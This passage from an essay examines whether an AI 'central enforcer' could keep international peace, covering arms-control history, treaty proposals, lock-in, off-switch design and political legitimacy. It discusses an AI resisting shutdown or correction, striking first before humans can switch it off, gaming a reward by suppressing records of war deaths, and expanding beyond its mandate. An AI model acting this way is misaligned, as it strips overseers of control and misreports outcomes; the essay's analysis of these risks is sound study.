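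Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would sign a convention banning nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have given up its few bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

Neither government conceded enough to reach an agreement. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go ahead without the Soviet Union, which had started its first reactor five days earlier. The Soviet Union later offered periodic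 inspections of declared sites, which the Americans considered inadequate. It tested a bomb in August 1949.

Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered, so a better plan might have failed too. But the negotiations still show the transition problem. Each side's proposal would have left the other side temporarily vulnerable, and the authority meant to protect both did not yet exist.

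### A joint AI project

Some recent proposals would put advanced AI under a similar authority. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a ban everywhere else. In 2025 Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill suggested learning from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States led Intelsat and began with a majority stake, but other countries shared in its ownership and benefits. An American-led AI project of this kind would be easier for the United States to accept than the consortium, but harder for China to accept.

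A joint project could reduce the fear behind MAIM, because each member would have its own staff inside and could see what the others were doing. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool their resources in such a project. But Acheson and Lilienthal's safeguard relied on delay, since a state that seized a plutonium plant would still have needed months to make bombs. That would be hard to copy with AI. A state that stole a finished model might have it running within hours, so members would have to guard the model against one another from the start.

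Neither proposal is a plan for an AI police force, and members who wanted one would still have to decide who could order it to act.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build a superintelligence under present conditions, whether alone or together. Their institute, MIRI, published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* alongside the book to illustrate what a ban enforced by states might look like. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An AI central enforcer that could defeat every army would almost certainly meet that definition, so the treaty would ban it.

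A new international agency would monitor any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Its Executive Council would have 15 members, with seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council but no veto. A simple majority could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

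The treaty's "Protective Actions" provision lets any member use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres if there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence or is about to. Members may act against states outside the treaty as well as against each other. Except in emergencies, they must try measures such as sanctions first. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and must not serve as a pretext for conquest or regime change. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The Executive Council then reviews the attack and can penalise the state for a bad decision.

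This is close to MAIM with written rules, and it answers the five questions about a guarantee far better than most peace plans. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies an assumption both schemes share, that there is some level of AI progress others can detect and stop in time.

But the review comes only after the strike. Members promise in advance not to retaliate against a justified strike or treat it as an act of aggression. A nuclear power would have to keep that promise just after a rival had bombed its territory, when it would be most tempted to break it. States outside the treaty would not have made the promise. MIRI cites precedents such as the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The proposal would be most useful against small states and private groups, but the greatest danger would come from using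 it against the countries that lead in AI.

### Peace before superintelligence

In 2021, John Draper proposed that states should instead make peace first, by committing to a Universal Global Peace Treaty before superintelligence arrives. He worries that if war is still normal by then, a state might use superintelligence to conquer the others, or the system might wage war on its own behalf. He hopes that a prior commitment to peace would lead fewer states to see the technology as a weapon.

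The treaty would rely on trust and enforcement that states currently lack. About sixty governments eventually joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Japan was one of the first to sign, and it invaded Manchuria three years later. A new pact might still make aggression harder to justify and give officials a reason to object to military projects. But states that could make such a treaty reliable would have little need for a central enforcer, and an unreliable treaty would give a rival no more reason than before to let one be built.

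### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these plans propose. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. China's statement a day later used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The incident channel could help if it lets one government explain that an attack came from a runaway AI agent and not from its army, but it falls far short of a system of inspections and penalties.

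On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it places no duties on other states. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

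No state appears to have proposed giving an AI system the power to enforce peace. In November 2024 the United States and China moved in the opposite direction on nuclear weapons, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

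## Whether the guarantee could be both permanent and correctable

Even if states built a central enforcer without going to war over it, they would disarm only if they expected it to last. They would also want a way to correct it if it began to punish the wrong people, but much of what would make it last would also make it harder to correct.

### How an AI institution could outlast its founders

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which the research organisation Forethought released in 2023, makes the most detailed case that such a system could last. Lock-in usually means that an institution or set of values has become extremely hard to change for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues define it as a large drop in uncertainty about how the future will turn out, which also covers rulers who could change course but never will.

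Past regimes fell because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, or the army changed sides. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI with roughly human abilities could remove all these causes.

The founders would first preserve their goal, which they could store in an AI system that had discussed many hard cases with them and could judge new ones. Copies in many places would survive any local disaster, and digital error correction would keep them accurate. For example, if each of three copies of a digit has a one-in-1,000 chance of changing by accident, a majority vote among them will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100 million. Longer calculations need more copies of each step, but the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so the extra computation stays manageable.

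They would then replace human officials with AI systems that shared the goal. A general can refuse an order or plan a coup, and even a loyal general eventually dies. Loyalty may matter more than mortality. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that dictators who did not age would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

AI officials would still have to learn about the world, and learning could change their goals even if their data were stored without error. The institution could reset them often and run an original copy to judge important decisions. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. If an idea kept drawing copies away from their original goals, the institution could stop anyone from exploring it.

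Finally, the institution could have no rivals. If it dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or becoming a rival power. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. At that price, one AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But they expect the price to fall a lot, and think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

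One of their examples is a system that permanently enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They think such an institution could pursue its goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one or that it would be possible as soon as AI reached human level. They consider the arguments about storage and rivals solid, but are less sure about loyalty, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its designers intend. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by halting all economic and technological change, though that would be a great sacrifice for peace.

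Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power that dominated the Earth would not rule permanently, because it would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. A government deciding whether to disarm would accept a much shorter guarantee, but it would want to know how likely the enforcer was to fail in the next few decades.

### The arithmetic of lasting

Small yearly risks add up. An enforcer with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, it has about the same chance of surviving a thousand years. In the four-period example, State A had to be 90 per cent sure of the guarantee before it would give up its chance to attack. To be that sure the guarantee would last a century, it would need an enforcer whose yearly risk of failure was no more than about one in 950.

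Nobody could confirm such a low risk by watching the system run. An enforcer with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a one-in-five chance of lasting its first thirty years without a failure, so three peaceful decades would be only modest evidence that it was safe.

The risk might also fall over time. If it started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the enforcer would have an 82 per cent chance of never failing. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how rulers could lower the risk deliberately. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. The essay calls this process "lock-in escape velocity", and it would work equally well for a bad government.

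A single enforcer would also fail everywhere at once. Suppose ten separate guarantors each protected one region, and each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. On average, one region would lose its protection every ten years, and the other nine could send help. If their failures were independent, all ten would almost certainly not fail in the same year. A worldwide enforcer with the same 1 per cent risk would leave each region unprotected just as often, but no other region could help, and most would have given up their weapons.

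Extra copies of the enforcer would not solve this problem, because they would share any flaw in its design. Error correction works when faults are independent, as when a stray particle damages one chip. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though each was running its software correctly. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how much control a dominant institution would need, mainly because some hacking attacks might do worldwide damage only if power were centralised. Systems built separately by different teams would be less likely to share a flaw, but more likely to give conflicting answers about what the enforcer should do.

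### What the machine would count as peace

Even a perfectly reliable enforcer would need a rule to enforce, and each of the obvious rules either allows something terrible or forbids something many people would defend.

| Rule | What it would allow | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| No army may cross a recognised border | A government killing its own people | Sending troops to stop the killing |
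| No state may use force first | Massing troops to frighten a neighbour into giving up land | Attacking an army that is about to invade |
| Nobody may use organised violence | Rule by a government that is too well entrenched to need violence | Self-defence, or an uprising against a tyrant |
| Keep deaths from war as low as possible | Conquest, if the victim does not resist | Defending a country when surrender would save lives |

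Several of these rules would have failed in the war that created Bangladesh. In 1971 Pakistan's army killed, by most estimates, hundreds of thousands of people in what was then East Pakistan. India armed the rebels there and sent troops across the border in November. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, and India then invaded openly and ended the killing within two weeks. An enforcer applying a rule about borders would have punished India and ignored the massacre. Under a rule about who used force first, the enforcer would have had to decide whether arming rebels counts as force. It would also have had to decide whether East Pakistan was a province in revolt or a new country under attack.

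A rule that counted only deaths would favour whoever threatened to kill the most people. If 10,000 people would die defending a province and none would die if it were handed over, an enforcer that considered only the present crisis would make the victim hand it over. An enforcer that looked further ahead might avoid this because it would encourage the next aggressor. But to stop people organising to fight, it might also ban political parties, censor the news and arrest anyone likely to start a rebellion, and this could reduce war deaths to zero.

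Writing a better rule would not be enough, because modern AI systems learn their goals through training. Goldstein points out that it is hard to define a training reward that matches what the designers want. If trainers rewarded an enforcer for each year in which few war deaths were recorded, it might learn to stop people from recording them. A goal that looks right in training can also lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A system trained on simulations in which quiet countries were always peaceful might mistake a terrorised population for a contented one.

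Finnveden and colleagues would keep the AI judge that had discussed hard cases with the founders, rather than rely on a short rule. *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. The judge could apply the founders' views to situations they had never imagined. But if the founders had disagreed about secession and signed a vague clause to hide their disagreement, the judge would have no shared view to apply.

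A ban on weapons of mass destruction would be easier to specify. Finnveden and colleagues note that a system enforcing one need not handle every borderline case exactly as its creators would, as long as it stops all egregious uses and seldom interferes with normal life. This standard suits nuclear weapons, because there is rarely much doubt about whether someone has exploded one. It would work less well for aggression in general, because many wars begin with borderline cases.

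### Who can switch it off?

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) distinguishes corrigibility from value-alignment, meaning the system wants to do good, and from control, meaning it could not do harm even if it tried. Nobody could fully control a central enforcer in this sense, because it would have to be able to defeat any army. People's safety would therefore depend on its values or its corrigibility, and according to the essay the two may conflict. A system that valued peace would have a reason to ignore a shutdown order it expected to lead to war.

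If people can switch the enforcer off, an aggressor will try to get control of the switch. In the four-period example, a 10 per cent chance that B would succeed would by itself reach the highest risk of failure that A could accept, leaving no room for any other kind of failure. If nobody can switch the enforcer off, B can't exploit a switch, but nobody can correct a bad definition of aggression either. The AI agents that exceeded their authority in July 2026 are a reason to want a switch.

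The off switch would also become harder to use over time. After decades of disarmament, shutting down the enforcer would leave most states nearly defenceless, and the first to rearm would have a large advantage over the rest. Governments might put up with a badly flawed enforcer to avoid a race to rearm.

They might also find it harder to see the flaws. *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that a worldwide institution has no outside competitors to push it to change. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

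Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. An enforcer built this way would resist force but obey a properly conducted vote. This is probably the best way to combine permanence with correction, but somebody must decide whether a vote was properly conducted. If the enforcer decides, it can reject votes that conflict with its goals, and if governments decide, an aggressor can bribe or threaten them.

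### Divided keys

Governments could make the switch harder to capture by dividing control of it. Suppose seven states each hold a key. If an aggressor tries to get the enforcer shut down, each state has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to bribes or threats and turning its key. If the enforcer needs to be shut down, each state has a 10 per cent chance of failing to turn its key.

| Keys needed | Chance that the aggressor succeeds | Chance that a justified shutdown fails |
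|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | Almost zero |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 7 of 7 | Almost zero | 52% |

Requiring a majority works very well here, but only because the states decide independently. If three of the seven belong to the aggressor's alliance and always do what the aggressor wants, the aggressor needs only one more key, and its chance of success rises to 34 per cent. The alliance could also block a justified shutdown 34 per cent of the time. Keys would therefore protect the enforcer less well in a world of rival blocs, where it would be most needed.

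A delay before shutdown would help against sudden capture. If the enforcer kept working for sixty days after a vote to stop it, an aggressor could not shut it down just before invading. But an enforcer that had started bombing the wrong country could also continue for sixty days, unless suspending its use of lethal force took fewer keys than shutting it down.

### Narrow mandates

Governments could also narrow the enforcer's job, for example to policing only nuclear weapons. It would then have fewer hard judgements to make, so people would need to correct it less often. But some states keep nuclear weapons because a neighbour has a much larger army, and they would be less safe if the enforcer took those weapons away without limiting the neighbour's army.

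Even an enforcer with a narrow mandate would have to be powerful. To disarm a nuclear power, it would need enough force to do many things outside its mandate. Only its goals would restrict it to the mandate, and those are the part of it that Finnveden and colleagues are least sure anyone can keep stable.

### Expiry dates

*How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions end after a set period, perhaps twenty years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued to Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. The essay also cites the satellite organisation Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. Talks on a permanent arrangement began after five years, and the arrangement took effect four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first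 agreements were temporary.

An expiry date is riskier in an agreement about war, because a state that is growing stronger can wait for the agreement to expire. In the four-period example, A attacks unless peace is worth at least 2.3 to it. If B concedes only what A could get by fighting after the guarantee expires, A would need a larger share of the prize while the guarantee lasted.

| Guarantee ends after | Share A needs until then |
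|---|---|
| Period 1 | No share is large enough |
| Period 2 | 90% |
| Period 3 | 70% |
| Period 4 | 57.5% |

A temporary guarantee can therefore prevent this war, as long as it lasts until after power shifts and compensates the declining state early. B would accept these terms too, since even the 90 per cent share would leave it with 1.7 over the four periods, compared with 1.5 from war.

The same problem affects agreements about AI itself. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Forethought considers two powers that each have an even chance of dominating the world. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, they value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to agree on 5,000 each. But they must agree before either knows who will win, because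 the winner would have little reason to share afterwards. If the agreement came up for renewal once the winner was known, the winner could refuse.

Early agreements could instead include an escape clause. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a summary of the same argument, suggests limiting how much the parties can stake and including a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when made. In the discussion that followed, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested the parties could agree only on general principles and trust wiser people in future to apply them fairly. Rivals who distrust each other now may find that hard to accept.

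Any expiry date also needs someone to enforce it, and an enforcer strong enough to defeat every army could ignore the date. Its designers could make it dependent on parts or fuel from human factories, so that it would stop working if the supply ended. But an aggressor could then disable the enforcer by seizing or bombing the factories.

### Would the enforcer keep the peace with people?

The enforcer could itself go to war with humanity. Goldstein identifies three likely causes of such a war, but he considers only AI systems about as powerful as humans. His analysis therefore applies better to an enforcer that is still being built than to one that already dominates the world.

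Humans and AIs might disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chances in a war from its test scores, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Many people may also assume that machines will always be docile, and so see no reason to bargain with them.

The balance of power would also keep shifting towards the AI. Its abilities might grow, sometimes suddenly, as it received more data and computing power, and it might learn to improve itself. Humans would then be in A's position, with a reason to shut the AI down while they still could. An AI that foresaw this might attack first. Goldstein adds that compromise over an off-switch is unusually difficult, because accepting one would itself weaken the AI. An enforcer that wanted to keep its goals would therefore have the strongest reason to resist a switch just before it became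 dominant.

If a war did start, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to choose it too.

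Human enemies often reach that level of trust through obvious boundaries, such as a river or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. They respect these boundaries partly because they fear retaliation in kind. An AI system might have no cities or civilians to lose, and its data centres might be in the middle of human cities.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, trading with AI systems, and perhaps giving them territory, such as Antarctica. Several of these measures would weaken a central enforcer. If people limited how fast its abilities grew, it could not stay ahead of new weapons, and if it had territory to lose, an aggressor could threaten that territory too.

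His argument assumes that the AI's goals conflict with ours. An enforcer with better goals would be less dangerous, but even if it sincerely wanted peace, it could still fight people who thought their uprising was just.

Korab-Karpowicz (2026) is much more hopeful in *The Declaration of Digital Peace*, a manifesto that lists "Prof. Artificial Intelligence" as co-author. He argues that peace and human life are "a supreme rational imperative" for advanced AI because nuclear war or the collapse of civilisation would destroy the power supplies and chips it depends on. He also claims that AI's search for truth makes it incompatible with total war, but accurate information is as useful for choosing targets as for making peace.

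The argument from survival is partly right, because an AI system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to keep its hardware running, and so to prevent a war that would destroy it. But this gives it no reason to stop a small war far from any data centre, or one that it expected to win. It would also have less reason to protect people once robots could run the power stations. And since people able to switch it off could also threaten its survival, the same motive would lead it to resist correction.

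Humans share an interest in avoiding ruinous wars, but commitment problems still lead them to fight. An AI system with an interest in peace could face the same problems. However, Korab-Karpowicz's declaration would keep AI decentralised rather than rely on a central enforcer, and it would ban machines from using lethal force on their own authority.

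## By what right a machine would keep the peace, and whose peace it would be

Suppose states have built a central enforcer that identifies aggressors correctly, punishes only the guilty and does not turn on the people it protects. Strength and reliability may still not give a machine the right to give orders, which any ruler needs to be legitimate. Governments would have good reason to obey it, but people can also have good reason to obey an armed robber, who has no such right.

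### Security first

Thomas Hobbes offers the simplest argument that protecting people would be enough to give a machine the right to keep the peace. In *Leviathan*, people without a common power hardly farm, trade or build, because anyone might take what they produce. They therefore have reason to obey any sovereign who can protect them, and Hobbes thinks a promise to obey is binding even if they made it out of fear of a conqueror. Their duty lasts as long as the protection does. He admits that a sovereign may abuse unlimited power, but thinks the worst abuses hardly compare with the miseries of civil war.

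Hobbes saw no need for a sovereign above states, but nuclear weapons make that view harder to defend. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 39 per cent. Many people would accept considerable interference from a machine that removed this risk.

In 1689, John Locke mocked the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by letting lions devour them. Likewise, an enforcer able to defeat every army could do more harm than any army it restrained. Hobbes's argument would also justify a cruel enforcer as readily as a fair one, as long as both kept people alive. And Hobbes compares the sovereign with a state of war, whereas most states are at peace most of the time. His argument is strongest where the alternative is catastrophe, but even there it gives no reason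 to accept a harsher enforcer than the danger requires.

### A master who means well

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. A rider may let a horse wander wherever it likes, but the horse is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence would dominate people in this sense however kindly it treated them. On Pettit's view, laws do not dominate citizens who can effectively contest them, and Sparrow adds that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a central enforcer, because it would have to be stronger than every army. Sparrow thinks even an AI that would never want to harm people would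 dominate them, since it still could harm them if it wanted to. To keep people free, its designers would have to make it incapable of wanting to, and he doubts that they could.

He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Governments under an enforcer might fail it. For example, a government might cancel an order for air defences it was entitled to buy, in case the machine classified them as preparations to attack.

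A supporter of the enforcer can answer that weak states are dominated already. An enforcer would free a small country from its large neighbour's power, but it would subject both countries to its own power. Pettit thinks domination varies in intensity and extent, so a machine that could only stop invasions would dominate the small country less than a neighbour that could annex it. But a machine strong enough to stop every invasion could also do much more than that.

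Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, questions whether people should want to be completely free of domination. He argues that if Sparrow is right, people should also hope there is no God, since God could interfere with them and they could do nothing about it. He then imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A friendly AI able to act against our wishes would stop the attack, and Luck thinks that future is better than one in which the AI could not. Parents similarly have power that their children cannot control. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while still letting somebody stop them for the right reasons.

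This fits an enforcer well, because a government planning a war of conquest should not have a veto over the police. But Pettit could agree, since arresting a thief does not dominate him if people can challenge the law and the police. Luck shows that it can be right to stop people against their will, but not that whoever stops them should be accountable to nobody. He also says he is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

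### Knowing best

Another argument for the enforcer is that it would judge disputes better than any government. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls this kind of reasoning the "expert/boss fallacy". He accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but thinks this doesn't settle who should rule, since an expert may be correct and still have no answer to the question "what makes you boss?"

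In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that some bosses can justify their authority, but not simply by knowing best. He thinks expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, leaving aside people with crazy views. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better justification than "because there are more of us". Thomas Mulligan makes the related objection that Estlund's standard would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy.

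Estlund's requirement is hard to dismiss between hostile states, though Caplan and Mulligan may be right about politics within one country. A machine built in California would not be generally acceptable in Beijing or Tehran, however accurate it was, at least until those governments had checked many of its judgements.

The strongest reply to Estlund comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and defends his "service conception" of authority. On this view, an authority is justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement, and if getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself.

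Suppose two states share a river border that shifts with every flood. Both have reason to avoid a war over a few islands, but each overrates its own claim. On Raz's view, the enforcer has authority over the islands if the states would avoid war more reliably by accepting the border it draws than by drawing their own. It would have a weaker claim to decide which country a people should belong to, because the people's own choice may matter more than anyone's idea of the right answer.

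Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz's approach requires people to be able to judge an authority's record. Judging an enforcer's record would be difficult because nobody can observe the wars that would have happened without it. A superintelligent enforcer might also influence the figures people used to judge it.

Raz's argument faces two further limits. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, agrees that expertise can justify political authority, but notes that many political questions are too complex for anyone to have robust expertise. An enforcer could have the technical expertise to trace a missile to its source without being an expert on which of two peoples has the better claim to a valley. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that obeying an expert is justified only if it does not recreate the problem the expert was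 supposed to solve. Governments would need an enforcer because they are biased judges of their own disputes, but they would be just as biased when judging whether the enforcer was fair.

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the term "guardianship" for rule by people with superior knowledge. He argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any group has ever shown. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, so the case against guardianship would need other grounds. Dahl gave one in a 1985 book on nuclear weapons, where he argued that decisions about them depend on moral judgements as well as technical ones. Even if a machine could predict exactly how a war would end, the prediction would not settle how much risk a people should run to stay independent.

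A different objection applies even to a machine that always judges correctly. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to rule by experts fail against rule by AI. But he thinks another objection survives, that AI rule would leave peoples too little opportunity to achieve anything moral together. For example, the French and Germans can be proud of their peace since 1945 because they built it and could have done otherwise. Losing that opportunity would be a real loss, but a small one compared with a nuclear war, and people under an enforcer that only stopped wars would still have plenty to achieve.

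### Rost's six tests

Rost examines a superintelligent authority much like a central enforcer with a narrow mandate, such as checking whether states are keeping a treaty. Other institutions keep the rest of their powers. Humans can suspend or dissolve the authority, and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He applies six tests, each of which he considers a necessary condition, and compares the authority with existing institutions that have unelected leaders or whose members know more than their overseers.

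| Test | What it asks | Existing comparison | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess and accept its reasons? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Fails for now; technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct or remove it? | Roman dictators | Unsolved; technical progress might help |
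| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | EU "yellow card" for national parliaments | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can everyone else cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

Existing institutions pass some tests reasonably well. Central bankers know more about money than most legislators, but they publish minutes, testify in public and can lose their jobs. The Roman dictator had almost unlimited power, but for six months at most, and Cincinnatus resigned 16 days after his appointment in 458 BC. A program that Wisconsin judges used to predict reoffending does worse, because its owner kept the method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges continue to consult it, but required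 warnings about the program's limits and did not let it determine sentences.

Limits on an institution's remit can also be weak. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected that an EU proposal on the right to strike intruded on their powers. The European Commission could legally have gone ahead anyway. It withdrew the proposal, but said this was because governments did not support it.

The four failures that Rost calls structural, in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience, would remain even if engineers solved today's technical problems. He thinks better institutional design might repair those in subsidiarity and resilience. Several systems that checked one another could reduce the danger of a single breakdown, although they might share the same flaws. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate.

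Those limits would be under constant pressure. Legislatures impressed by the machine's work might give it more power, or it might exceed its powers in an emergency and win approval afterwards. Its job would also be vaguely defined from the start. An enforcer created to ban nuclear weapons might move on to missiles, then to rocket factories, then to universities that teach rocket engineering, with a plausible reason for each step.

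Rost thinks political philosophy needs new ideas about legitimacy and non-domination. A government can justify its power to citizens only if they can follow its reasons, and citizens can contest its decisions only if they can tell when it has gone wrong. Both depend on what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. He adds that losing this similarity would weaken several safeguards at once, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the machine. The safeguards would tend to fail to catch the same abuses, as would AI judges trained on the same data.

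### Do rulers and ruled need similar minds?

Rost's point about safeguards failing together is probably his most useful contribution, but his larger claim about similar minds is less convincing. He defines a gap in ability as "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the authority well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so the safeguards fail by definition. Rost answers the charge of circularity by saying that his tests give varied results for human institutions. That is true, but it does not show that an actual enforcer would be that far ahead of its overseers on the questions it had to decide.

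People can often check an answer they could not have found. Few could work out in their heads which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. An enforcer might identify an aggressor by methods nobody understood and still produce satellite images, intercepted orders and a captured drone as evidence. Rost argues that a superintelligence would lose its advantage if it could use only reasoning that people can follow. He confuses how it finds an answer with how it justifies one. The problem he describes is more serious for predictions, such as a claim that a state will attack next month unless the enforcer bombs it today. Governments could therefore forbid the enforcer to use force on evidence they could not check, though this would limit its ability to prevent wars.

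Domination comes from unequal power rather than from differences between minds. Conquered peoples have usually understood their conquerors' reasons well, and were dominated because they could not resist. A fairly stupid machine with an unbeatable army would also dominate people, whereas a brilliant adviser with no army or other means of control would not necessarily do so. Pettit's theory already clearly implies that an unchecked enforcer dominates. A way to check the enforcer is still missing, and that is mainly a problem of power.

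### Policies for a world with superintelligence

Rost's tests ask whether an arrangement is acceptable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask instead how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever their politics. They list twelve desirable features of policy under four headings:

- **Efficiency:** safe superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, developers take care to make it safe, the transition does not cause too much chaos, and somebody can stabilise the world if a failure to cooperate would otherwise be catastrophic.
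- **Allocation:** everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the benefits, widely acceptable causes receive support if they need only a tiny fraction of total resources, and wealth and power do not shift more than necessary.
- **Population:** nobody mistreats digital minds that can suffer, and societies coordinate decisions about creating new beings.
- **Process:** decision-makers are wise and understand the technology, can act quickly, and can adapt old rules to new circumstances.

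The provision for stabilising the world comes closest to a central enforcer. It might mean having the option to establish a singleton, but only if catastrophe would otherwise follow. That condition makes it more careful than Hobbes's argument, which recommends a sovereign wherever one is absent. Someone would still have to decide whether catastrophe was coming, and anyone who hoped to control the singleton would have a motive to say it was.

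The list is also in tension with Rost's tests. Fast, decisive global action leaves less time for anyone to question it. The twelve features do not include legitimacy, consent or accountability, although Bostrom and colleagues discuss them. They suggest that people may have to abandon some existing principles, reinterpret others and protect others more strongly.

Consent is their clearest example. They imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. If the enforcer had this ability, a treaty in which every state accepted its rule would do little to show that its rule was legitimate. They suggest that a person's consent might count only if that person had a qualified AI adviser of their own. States would need the same protection, and small ones would probably have to get their advisers from the great powers.

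Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness requires compensating people for risks they did not choose. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger if others built a superintelligence. Azerbaijan's recent history also shows that limiting shifts in wealth and power, though often sensible, can protect an unjust arrangement.

### Negative and positive peace

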